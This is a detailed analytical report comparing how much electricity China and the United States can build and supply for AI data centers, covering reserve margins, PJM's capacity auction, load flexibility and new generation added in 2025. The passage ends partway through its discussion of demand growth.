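# China's and the United States' capacity to build electricity for AI

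## Electricity, AI compute and the claim that China has the advantage

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, buildings that house specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI compute is the total calculating power of the chips that a country or company can run for AI. More compute allows larger models, more experiments and more users, and the chips use electricity whenever they run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares a data center that Meta is building with Seattle's peak electricity demand. The data center's first phase should have a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts by early 2028.

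China and the United States lead the world in AI and are its two largest producers of electricity. China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity several times as fast, while the United States has most of the AI compute. Since 2025, several American technology executives have argued that China's electricity could reverse the American lead in compute.

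The question would be more urgent in a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise much faster than before. Demand for compute could then jump within months, but power plants and transmission lines take years to build. The capacity each country already had, or could build unusually fast, would matter more than its plans.

### From power plant to chip

A power plant generates electricity and uses a little of it to run itself. Transmission lines carry the rest across country at high voltage, which reduces the amount lost as heat. Transformers at a substation near the data center lower the voltage. Equipment inside the building lowers it again and feeds the electricity to racks of servers, which contain the chips. The chips turn nearly all of the electricity they use into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove this heat also use electricity.

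Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power a site draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the best large sites at about 1.1 to 1.2 and older ones at 1.5 to 1.7. According to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, Chinese data centers averaged 1.48 at the end of a three-year government program, and the government then set a goal of 1.25 for large ones by 2025. Memory, networking and ordinary processors also use some of the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the share used by graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, at only about 40% of a site's power.

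A site that receives 1 gigawatt and has a PUE of 1.2 can give its servers about 830 megawatts, of which the GPUs take perhaps 400. At a PUE of 1.48, the servers get about 680 megawatts, so the same connection supports nearly a fifth less computing. All the steps also have to be ready at once, because a finished power plant sits idle if a line or transformer is missing, as does a finished building without chips.

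### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and a worked example

A gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, measures how fast a plant produces electricity or a data center uses it, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total amount produced or used. A plant running at one gigawatt all year produces 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours.

Headlines about power plants nearly always give nameplate capacity, the most a plant can produce under ideal conditions. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year divided by what it would produce running at nameplate capacity all year. Firm capacity is the part of nameplate capacity that grid operators can count on when demand is highest.

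1 GW of solar panels and 1 GW of gas turbines can generate different amounts of electricity in a year. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, counted about 151 GW of large solar plants at the end of 2025. These plants generated 296 TWh that year, according to EIA data. Running at full power all year, they would have generated 1,323 TWh, so their capacity factor was about 22%. The true figure is a little higher because some of the panels started operating partway through the year. At 22%, 1 GW of solar generates about 2 TWh a year, an average of 0.22 GW.

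American gas plants ran at only about 40% of capacity, but in their case because operators leave many of them off until demand rises. A gas plant that supplies a data center can run almost without pause. If we assume it is down for 15% of the year for maintenance and breakdowns, 1 GW of gas capacity generates 7.4 TWh a year, an average of 0.85 GW.

A data center that draws 1 GW day and night needs 8.76 TWh a year. About 4.5 GW of solar would generate that much, but the site would lose power every evening unless it had batteries or another plant as backup. After sunset on a winter day, solar panels alone contribute no firm capacity, while a 1 GW gas plant contributes most of its 1 GW.

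### The size of the two systems

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, roughly a third of the world's total, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026). The United States generated 4,429 TWh that year, according to the EIA. At the end of 2025, the latest date with comparable capacity figures for both countries, China had 3,890 GW, according to Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026), and the United States had 1,281 GW.

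| | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | 4,429 TWh | 2.4 |
| The same, as an average rate | 1,210 GW | 506 GW | 2.4 |
| Installed capacity, end of 2025 | 3,890 GW | 1,281 GW | 3.0 |
| Average output as a share of capacity | 31% | 39% | |

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) that the country had 4,160 GW of installed generating capacity at the end of October 2026, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind.

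China's lead looks about a quarter larger by capacity than by output, and wind and solar explain much of the difference. They made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). In the United States they made up about 24% of capacity and 17% of output. The American total is also slightly lower because of how EIA counts it. EIA reports what plants can deliver in summer heat instead of nameplate capacity, and it lists some 60 GW of rooftop and other small solar separately. Adding the small solar lowers the ratio of Chinese to American capacity to 2.9.

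None of this threatens the basic result. China's system is more than twice as large by the measure least favorable to it.

### How much of it AI uses

Data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, some 1.5% of the world's electricity, mostly for e-mail, video, banking and other ordinary services. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites IEA figures of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centers and 330 TWh for the rest. The AI figure works out to an average of about 18 GW. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centers as a whole.

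The Energy Institute's total for all data centers is about 60% above the IEA's, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW of AI data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025 is also higher than the IEA's 18 GW, but the two roughly agree once the difference in what they measure is taken into account. Epoch AI counted the power that sites could draw at the end of the year, while the IEA averaged the power they drew over a year of very fast growth. If growth was steady, AI-focused sites were drawing around 22 GW by December. That is a bit over 70% of Epoch AI's capacity figure, which is plausible because data centers seldom run every server at full load.

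Our World in Data estimates that all data centers together use about 5% of US electricity, and that AI-focused ones probably use around 2%. That is roughly 220 TWh and 90 TWh a year, or average draws of 25 GW and 10 GW.

AI's electricity use in China is harder to estimate. In *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA projected that data center consumption would grow between 2024 and 2030 by about 240 TWh (130%) in the United States and about 175 TWh (about 170%) in China. These figures imply that in 2024 data centers used around 185 TWh in the United States and around 100 TWh in China, close to 1% of China's electricity. If AI accounted for one-third of data center electricity use in China, as it does worldwide, it drew about 4 GW on average.

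A rougher estimate gives a similar result. Human Progress quotes an Epoch AI study of large AI supercomputers in which the United States owned about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. Fifteen percent of 30 GW is 4.5 GW. The study did not cover every machine, and Chinese chips tend to draw more power for the same work, so the evidence only supports an estimate of "a few gigawatts". Ownership figures can also include chips located abroad. For example, Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies, wherever their chips are located.

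Data centers account for a much larger share of US electricity demand growth than of China's. China's total electricity use rose by 5% in 2025, to 10,400 TWh, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The increase, about 500 TWh, was slightly more than all the world's data centers used. American demand grew by 2%, and data centers caused around half of the increase, the IEA found in *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. The research firm BloombergNEF projects that data centers will account for 38% of American demand growth between 2024 and 2030 and 6% of Chinese growth, as reported in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026).

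### Who made the claim, and what they wanted

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in *Build AI in America* (July 2025) that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. It reached this figure in two ways. First, it took outside forecasts, such as RAND's 117 GW for AI worldwide in 2028, and assumed that the United States would keep its share of nearly half. Second, it started from the largest training runs. It expected a single run to need a 5 GW data center in 2028 and a handful of companies to compete at that level, so training alone would take 20 to 25 GW. Many forecasters expected inference, the everyday use of finished models, to need at least as much.

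The IEA is far more cautious. In its central case, AI-focused data centers use 465 TWh worldwide in 2030, an average of 53 GW. That would take perhaps 75 GW of capacity if sites use about the same share of their capacity as in 2025. Anthropic's estimate would put two-thirds of that capacity in one country by 2028. Some critics think the IEA is too conservative, and Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend holds. Much of the argument about power is about which forecast to believe, since a grid that could comfortably meet the demand the IEA projects might fall far short of the higher forecasts.

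Anthropic said that China connected more than 400 gigawatts in 2024 while the United States connected several dozen, and that construction permits take three to six months in China while American reviews take years. It did not want the United States to copy the Chinese system, but it thought the executive branch could act without new laws. It asked the executive branch to open federal land to data centers, shorten environmental reviews, use the Department of Energy's powers to get transmission lines past slow state approvals, and order utilities to connect particular sites if national security required it. It also wanted loans for makers of turbines and grid equipment, and reserves of their products.

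Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in the summer of 2025 and wrote on X that people everywhere she went treated energy as a given, a "solved problem". The post spread widely. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reported it in Fortune, along with Ma's caution that she is not an energy expert. The attitude she described is decent evidence that data center developers in China were not struggling to get power, but it is little evidence of how much power was available.

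Ma makes a narrower claim in her later *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. She calls the problem solved "at least for the near term" and says China's difficulty is turning electricity into compute. She also cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that, through 2030, AI in China will need power equal to 1–5% of what the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50–70% for AI in the United States. Ma did not ask any government to act, but her company sells investors trips to see China's energy industry.

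OpenAI named China's lead in adding electricity capacity the "Electron Gap" in *Electrons Are Destiny*, published in September 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, repeated the phrase in an October 27 letter to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) compared China's 429 GW of new capacity in 2024 with 51 GW in the United States, and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

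Lehane asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover transformers, AI servers and AI data centers, along with grants, loans and loan guarantees for suppliers. He also asked for a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum and rare earths, money to train workers, faster permits, and quicker grid connections for large users that agree to use less power when the grid is strained. OpenAI, which had almost 7 GW of its own sites planned at the time, stood to gain from nearly all of this. The target is also imprecise, because Lehane did not specify what kind of capacity he meant. Over a year, 100 GW of solar would average about 22 GW of output, compared with about 85 GW for 100 GW of steadily running gas.

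Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds its own data centers, made the strongest version of this claim. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026, he called electrical power the limiting factor for deploying AI and predicted that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, "except for China". Yew and Wen report that he has also predicted China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. In the Davos remarks that Energy Connects reported, Musk did not ask the government to do anything. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a milder version of the point a month before Davos. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had told Congress in 2025 that the country needed energy "in all forms", and quickly.

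Most of these people run or advise companies that would profit from cheaper power and faster access to it, and pointing to a foreign rival is useful in Washington. Their numbers are therefore worth checking, but the basic figures on generation and capacity are accurate.

### Two questions in one claim

When the speakers infer from the numbers that "China has the advantage," they conflate two questions: which country builds more electricity supply, and which can turn electricity into more compute.

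China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but the United States currently runs more AI. American AI draws at least twice as much power as Chinese AI, and the gap is wider when measured by calculations done. China is not short of electricity in total, since 1% of its annual generation would supply an average of 12 GW, more than all American AI-focused data centers used in 2025. If Chinese companies are not using that 1%, the likelier explanation is that they lack the chips, which is the usual reply to Musk and OpenAI.

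A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits total output, so that adding more of the other inputs would not help. Musk's Davos remark fits this idea quite well, but it does not show that China has more chips running. If China can turn on every chip it has and American companies cannot, then American companies are constrained by power and Chinese companies by chips. An American company with GPUs waiting in a warehouse gets more compute from each new megawatt that reaches its site, while a Chinese company whose chips all have power gets no more compute from another solar farm in Qinghai until more chips arrive.

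## How much spare capacity each country has

Planners measure spare capacity by the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A grid with 120 GW of capacity and a peak demand of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 20%. Every grid needs some margin because plants break down and extreme weather pushes demand above forecasts. The size of the margin depends heavily on what counts as capacity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that sets reliability standards for the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico, counts wind and solar at less than nameplate capacity. NERC also subtracts from peak demand the demand that customers have agreed to switch off, as its *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) explains.

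The best-known comparison of the two countries comes from David Fishman, an analyst of China's power sector. He told Roytburg that China's reserve margin had never dipped below 80–100%, while regional grids in the United States typically operate with 15%. The Chinese figure is consistent with a margin calculated from nameplate capacity. The American figure refers to firm capacity, and it is closer to the minimum that planners aim for than to what most regions have. The American margin is also large when calculated from nameplate capacity, which at 1,281 GW is 69% above the peak of about 759 GW that EIA recorded in July 2025.

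### China's margin, counted two ways

China's electricity demand peaked at 1,508 GW in July 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. The country had 3,890 GW of capacity at the end of that year, which gives a nameplate margin of 158%, well above Fishman's range. Excluding wind and solar lowers the margin to 36%. The remaining capacity is about 2,050 GW, made up of roughly 1,540 GW of coal, gas and other thermal plants, 450 GW of hydropower and 60 GW of nuclear.

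| China | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand (GW) | 1,192 | 1,290 | 1,508 |
| All capacity, end of year (GW) | 2,377 | 2,564 | 3,890 |
| Margin on all capacity | 99% | 99% | 158% |
| Capacity without wind and solar (GW) | 1,743 | 1,806 | 2,050 |
| Margin without wind and solar | 46% | 40% | 36% |

Between 2021 and 2025, China added about 1,200 GW of wind and solar and about 310 GW of other capacity, while peak demand rose by about 310 GW. Its spare capacity therefore grew if wind and solar are counted, but spare capacity from plants that can run at night stayed at about 550 GW and shrank as a share of peak demand.

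Leaving out wind and solar is a crude way to estimate firm capacity. It overstates hydropower, because dams cannot all run at full power in a dry year. Counting hydropower at 70% lowers the margin to 27%. The method also understates what wind, solar and batteries contribute. North American grids added 30.5 GW of nameplate solar capacity in the year before summer 2026, and NERC expected 16.4 GW of it to be available at peak demand. Counting Chinese solar at the same 54% would raise China's margin to about 79%, close to Fishman's number, but only on a sunny afternoon.

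Newer figures give a similar result. By the end of October 2026, China had about 2,120 GW of capacity other than wind and solar, which would exceed even a peak demand of 1,600 GW by more than 30%.

The margin also gives a rough limit on new data centers. If China held 15% in reserve, its 2,050 GW could serve a peak of about 1,780 GW, which leaves room for about 275 GW of new load running day and night. With hydropower at 70% and a 20% reserve, the room shrinks to about 90 GW. Even the lower figure is many times the few gigawatts that AI now uses in China.

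### The American regions

The same crude method gives the United States a margin of about 28%, since it has roughly 970 GW of capacity other than wind and solar. China's margin by this measure is 36%, so the gap is much smaller than the one between 100% and 15%. China's lead is larger in gigawatts, with about 540 GW of capacity above peak demand compared with 215 GW in the United States.

A national margin hides large regional differences. NERC projected these margins for summer 2026, using its own credit for wind, solar and batteries:

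| Region | Projected margin | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | 68% | 14% |
| Southeast (Georgia, Alabama and nearby areas) | 37% | 15% |
| New York | 34% | 15% |
| Midwest and part of the South (MISO) | 31% | 15% |
| Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest (PJM) | 26% | 19% |
| New England | 14% | 13% |

China's margin of 27–36% would fall in the middle of this table. For the ten regions that cover Texas and most of the country east of the Rockies, NERC's figures add up to 847 GW of resources and 639 GW of peak demand, a combined margin of 32%. After setting aside their target reserves, these regions have room for about 96 GW of new load, including 37 GW in Texas.

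Texas's share is the least dependable. The state's margin rose from 43% to 68% in one year, partly because it added solar and batteries and partly because ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, lowered its demand forecast. Solar helps at the afternoon peak, but the risk of a shortage is greatest at 9 p.m. The other 59 GW depends on normal summer weather, no further growth in other demand, and lines that can carry the power to the data center.

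NERC expected every region to have enough capacity for a normal summer, but put two American regions, New England and the Northwest, at elevated risk in more extreme conditions. New England had almost no capacity above its target. The Northwest gets 55% of its electricity from hydropower, and Washington's snowpack held 52% of its normal water on April 1. In *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*, written for the consultancy Grid Strategies, Brooks (2026) argued that even these two regions had enough capacity. Brooks also counted projects that were likely to connect, emergency measures and imports that neighbors had not guaranteed, which put every region 5–93% above its target reserves. The imports are the weakest part of the case, since a heat wave can leave neighboring regions short at the same time.

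NERC's outlook for winter 2026–27 found that resources had improved, but that limits on pipelines and transmission lines could still cause shortfalls in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). A gas plant counts toward the margin even if gas can't reach it on the coldest night of the year. NERC also found that the energy unavailable because of breakdowns rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh at coal plants and 19.1 TWh at gas plants (DiGangi, 2026, *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*). The combined increase is equivalent to losing 6.7 GW of generation for the whole year.

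The longer outlook is worse. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that 13 of its 23 regions, some of them Canadian, face a risk of shortage within ten years. Utilities expected the combined summer peak to grow by 224 GW over the decade, 69% more than they had expected a year earlier, and data centers accounted for most of the increase. Over the same period, owners were planning or considering retiring 105 GW of existing plants.

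These numbers depend on forecasts that utilities submitted in mid-2025. ERCOT and PJM have since found that some large projects had slowed or fallen through, although requests for later years kept rising. In its reply to NERC, Grid Strategies called the assessment too pessimistic and argued that all regions could meet their summer needs in 2030 if data centers use much less power than expected and NERC's other assumptions are also corrected. The criticism is fair, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to grow quickly, because the optimistic case relies partly on AI needing less power.

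### PJM's capacity auction

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It buys firm capacity in advance through an auction, so the results show how much owners will commit.

PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year that runs from June to May and calculates how much firm capacity it needs to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years. Power plant owners and customers willing to cut their use offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until supply meets a demand curve, which sets how much it will pay for each additional megawatt. All accepted sellers receive the same price. They must be available during that year, and they earn separate income from any electricity they sell.

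PJM trades firm capacity using its own measure, "unforced capacity", which PJM (2026) defines as a plant's maximum output, adjusted for how reliably the plant should perform when the system is at greatest risk. In the July 2026 auction, which covered June 2028 to May 2029, 1 GW of PJM's benchmark plant type counted as 0.79 GW of unforced capacity.

PJM needed 156,013 MW of capacity. The auction secured 138,318 MW, and utilities that arrange their own supply provided another 10,864 MW. That left PJM 6,831 MW short, even though the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, or about $119 million a year for 1 GW of firm capacity. The previous auction had also fallen short, by about 6,500 MW. Before these two auctions, PJM as a whole had never missed its requirement.

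The price cap explains little of the immediate shortfall. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), sellers offered 139,595 MW, of which only about 1,280 MW was offered above the cap. Buying all of that would still have left PJM about 5,550 MW short. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* put the price without the cap at $554.72. A price that high might eventually attract more plants, but the auction took place only 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW, while forecast peak demand had risen by nearly 1,400 MW since the previous auction.

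The shortfall in the auction leaves PJM with a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of its 20% target, which raises the risk of shortages but does not mean blackouts will follow. For 2020/21, the margin was 23.3% and capacity cost less than a quarter as much.

The 14.7% is lower than the 26% that NERC gave PJM for summer 2026, mostly because the two figures assume different peak demand. NERC used a peak of 156 GW, before subtracting demand that customers had agreed to cut, while PJM's requirement for 2028/29 implies about 166 GW. With that higher peak, NERC's method would give about 19%. Another reason for the difference is that some plants sell their capacity elsewhere or have permission not to bid.

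PJM has responded by proposing a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity. An ordinary auction pays for a single year, which gives investors little certainty about the revenue of a plant that will run for decades. The backstop would offer contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of at most $555 per megawatt per day, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Filling the whole gap at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year. PJM would charge the companies that supply electricity to customers, in proportion to the growth of large loads in their areas. If data centers sign their own contracts for new supply, PJM would buy less.

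The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, accepted most of the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months. Its main concern was how PJM would divide the costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM filed an amended version on October 29. It now wants to take bids in March 2027 and announce the results on May 10, about a year before the 2028/29 delivery year starts. Most new gas plants could not be ready by then, so the backstop would help more in later years.

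PJM's backstop procurement might also be far smaller than planned. Analysts at the bank Jefferies said PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If they are right, about nine-tenths of the shortage came from data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028. But forecasts can rise again. A study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission modeled several futures for PJM, and the worst had shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's standard (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). PJM has scheduled its next regular auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026.

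### Goldman Sachs's 400 gigawatts

Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers will need (Gordon 2026, *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*). That implies worldwide data center demand of about 130 GW.

Any such forecast subtracts expected peak demand from expected capacity, so a small error in either can change the result greatly. The result also depends on whether "spare" means everything above the peak or only what is left after the grid has kept a reserve. If China's peak grows by 4% a year, it will rise from 1,508 GW in 2025 to about 1,835 GW in 2030. Having 400 GW above that peak would require 2,235 GW of firm capacity. China could reach that by adding 37 GW a year to the 2,050 GW it had at the end of 2025, and it added about 70 GW in the first ten months of 2026. If "spare" means everything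 above the peak, China already had more than 400 GW to spare in 2025, so Goldman's forecast would be a decline.

If grid operators first set aside a 15% reserve, the same 400 GW requires about 2,510 GW of firm capacity, so China would have to add 92 GW a year, slightly more than its pace in 2026. If peak demand grew 5% a year instead of 4%, the 2030 peak would be another 90 GW higher. The forecast is plausible under either definition, but to meet the stricter one, China would have to keep building coal, gas, nuclear and hydropower plants quickly, or add enough batteries to make its wind and solar dependable.

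Spare capacity at the peak also doesn't guarantee enough energy over the whole year. Data centers that drew 400 GW all year would use 3,500 TWh, a third of what China generated in 2025. Solar and wind could supply some of it. If idle coal plants supplied it all, they would burn more than a billion tonnes of coal a year. Fishman says China could use such plants if AI demand outran renewables, though he calls this "not preferable". He is probably right for a few tens of gigawatts, but at 400 GW coal could run short, as it did in 2021.

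### The shortages of 2021 and 2022

In September 2021, about 20 Chinese provinces rationed electricity. Factories closed for days at a time, and in the northeast some homes and traffic lights lost power without warning. Yet China's nameplate margin that year was 99%. Excluding wind and solar, it was still 46%, higher than in 2025.

Coal had become scarce and expensive, while the government limited what power plants could charge. Many plants lost money on each unit of electricity and cut their output or ran low on fuel. Some provinces also ordered factories to close to meet annual energy targets. In October the government let coal power prices move up to 20% above or below the benchmark and pushed mines to produce more. Since 2024 it has also paid coal plants a fixed amount to stay available, which makes it easier to keep plants that seldom run.

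The 2022 shortage had a different cause, a drought in the southwestern province of Sichuan, which gets about 80% of its electricity from hydropower. In August the drought cut the output of Sichuan's dams by around half, just as a heat wave raised demand for air conditioning. The province shut many factories for more than a week. It still kept sending some electricity to Shanghai and other eastern areas, because the dams had been built partly to supply them and long-term agreements governed the deliveries.

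Provinces still limit how much of China's national surplus can reach a province that is short of power. Provincial governments and grid companies settle much of the electricity trade between provinces in advance, often with fixed schedules for each transmission line. A province may also prefer to run its own coal plants instead of buying from a neighbor, because local plants provide jobs and tax revenue. The central government is building a national electricity market to make this trade more flexible. Until that market works well, a margin calculated for China as a whole overstates the spare capacity that any one province can use.

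The two shortages show that a reserve margin of 36%, or even 99%, cannot guarantee power when coal or water runs short. They don't show that China would struggle to power AI. A few gigawatts of data centers use very little power compared with the factories that Sichuan shut, and a government that considered AI a priority could protect the data centers from power cuts.

### Idle hours and load flexibility

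A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in its few busiest hours, so many plants are partly idle the rest of the time. The United States generated an average of 506 GW in 2025, about two-thirds of its peak demand. China's average was about 80% of its peak, largely because industry uses a larger share of its electricity and runs around the clock. The United States therefore has more spare capacity than China outside peak hours, relative to peak demand.

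Data centers could use that room if they had load flexibility, the ability to briefly draw less power when the grid is strained. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated how much new load would fit. It used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each area. Together they served about 95% of American peak demand.

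The researchers assumed that each area's system could serve no more than its highest recorded summer and winter demand. They then added the same new load to every hour, reducing it whenever total demand would otherwise exceed that limit. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would otherwise have used in a year.

| Share of the new load's annual electricity cut | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
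|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The 76 GW equals about 10% of US peak demand and three times the average draw of all US data centers in 2025. PJM alone could take about 18 GW at the 0.5% level. At least half of the new load would still run in 88% of the hours with cuts. PJM requires 0.94 MW of firm capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, so about 7.3 GW of load that reliably stopped drawing from the grid in the worst hours would have eliminated its auction shortfall.

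The estimate does not account for transmission lines, so some of the spare capacity may be in places that a data center cannot use. It also assumes that a system can reach its record peak output whenever the new load needs it. But operators take many plants offline for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is usually low. NERC warned that early heat in March 2026 had raised demand while plants were still out for repairs. A data center that ran through spring and autumn would leave less time for maintenance, or face more cuts than the study suggests.

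Early tests show that AI sites can reduce their power use, though on a much smaller scale. In Phoenix in 2025, the software company Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility to cut the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours. The software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and protected the rest. A 25% reduction would cover only the milder cuts in the Duke study. For deeper cuts, a site would need to stop more of its computing or switch to its own batteries or generators.

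In Texas, the demand that the grid operator, ERCOT, could count on customers to cut rose from 3.3 GW in summer 2025 to 5.1 GW in summer 2026. NERC attributed the increase to large computing loads. Many of these are cryptocurrency mines, which can easily stop when electricity becomes expensive. An AI company with costly chips and waiting customers has more to lose from an interruption, but a few dozen hours a year may be worth accepting to connect sooner. Some grid operators now offer or require such arrangements for new data centers.

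Grid operators also need to know when data centers will cut their demand. In one incident in the eastern United States, about 1,500 MW of load, mostly data centers, switched to backup power without warning after a disturbance on the grid. The sudden drop in demand pushed voltage and frequency too high. Flexible data centers can free up capacity for one another only if they leave the grid and return to it on the operator's schedule.

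## How much new generation each country adds in a year

China added about 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, more than any country had added in one year. The United States added 53 GW, its highest total since 2002. China's additions were about ten times those of the United States, up from about eight times in 2024, the year OpenAI used for its "Electron Gap".

Neither total shows how much new electricity an AI company could buy. Solar panels made up well over half of the Chinese additions, and batteries made up more than a quarter of the American ones. Demand from homes, factories and other ordinary customers also grew in both countries.

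### What each total counts

China's additions included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to PVTIME's *315GW+119GW*, which summarizes the official statistics. That leaves about 109 GW from other sources. In the first ten months of the year, China added 65.1 GW of coal, gas and other thermal plants, 8.4 GW of hydropower and 1.5 GW of nuclear, according to official figures in Zhang (2025), *Global coal demand to peak by 2030*. If November and December had the same mix, the full-year additions were about 95 GW of thermal plants, 12 GW of hydropower and 2 GW of nuclear.

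The five sources in Zhang's breakdown add up exactly to the official ten-month total, so the Chinese figure leaves out batteries, though it includes rooftop solar. For the American figure, EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) counts 15 GW of batteries and 27.2 GW of large solar plants, but leaves out rooftop and other small solar, which grows by perhaps 5 GW a year. Wind added a little under 6 GW, and most of the remaining 5 GW was gas.

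Without batteries and with rooftop solar, the American total falls to about 43 GW and the ratio rises to 13. But China also built far more batteries. Its battery-type storage grew from about 74 GW to 136 GW during 2025. Counting batteries and rooftop solar in both countries gives about 605 GW for China and 58 GW for the United States, which returns the ratio to about ten. The headline comparison is roughly right because the omission of rooftop solar from the American total offsets the omission of batteries from the Chinese total.

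### Converting the additions into energy

Each source needs its own capacity factor. China's wind and solar plants produced 22% of its electricity in 2025, about 2,330 TWh, from capacity that averaged roughly 1,620 GW over the year. Their combined capacity factor was about 16%, which is consistent with 13% for solar and 23% for wind. The same calculation gives 24% for large American solar plants and 34% for American wind. American developers tend to build in sunnier and windier places, and Chinese plants more often have to cut their output because the grid can't take all of it.

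China's coal and gas plants ran at about 48% of capacity, compared with 40% for American gas plants. The table shows how much new plants would generate in a full year if they performed like existing ones, except that it uses typical figures for hydropower and nuclear.

| Added in 2025 | China (GW) | Capacity factor | Yearly output (TWh) | US (GW) | Capacity factor | Yearly output (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
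| Solar, including rooftop | 315 | 13% | 360 | 32 | 23% | 65 |
| Wind | 119 | 23% | 240 | 6 | 34% | 17 |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 95 | 48% | 400 | 5 | 40% | 18 |
| Hydropower | 12 | 36% | 40 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear | 2 | 90% | 15 | – | – | – |
| Total | 543 | | 1,055 | 43 | | 100 |

China's 543 GW should therefore produce electricity at an average rate of about 120 GW, and the American additions at about 11 GW. The ratio is still between ten and eleven. For wind and solar alone it would be only about seven, because Chinese wind and solar plants produce less per gigawatt than American ones. Coal and gas account for the difference. They were about a sixth of China's new capacity but make up 38% of the expected output. If needed, they could run at a capacity factor of 85% and generate about 710 TWh a year instead of 400.

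### Converting them into firm capacity

A rough estimate of firm capacity on a winter evening might count nearly all of the nameplate capacity of nuclear, 85% for coal and gas, 70% for hydropower, 10% for wind and none for solar. By that measure, China added about 103 GW of firm capacity in 2025, around 20 times the roughly 5 GW added by the United States.

Counting batteries brings the ratio of China's new firm capacity to the United States' back down to nine. If the evening peak lasts four hours, a battery that can run at full power for two hours counts for half its rated power. Chinese batteries last 2.61 hours on average, according to China's National Energy Administration (2026), and new American ones last about three. The batteries added in 2025 therefore provide 40 GW of firm capacity in China and 11 GW in the United States, which brings the totals to 143 GW and 16 GW.

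The result for the United States depends almost entirely on batteries, which help only if the grid has spare electricity earlier in the day to charge them. Batteries can power a data center through an evening peak but not through a week of cold, windless weather. China's new coal plants can supply power for the whole week as long as they have fuel.

### What remains after demand growth

China's electricity consumption grew by about 494 TWh in 2025. Services and households accounted for half of the growth, according to China Information News (2026). Consumption in services, which include data centers and electric vehicle charging, grew by 8.2%, or about 150 TWh.

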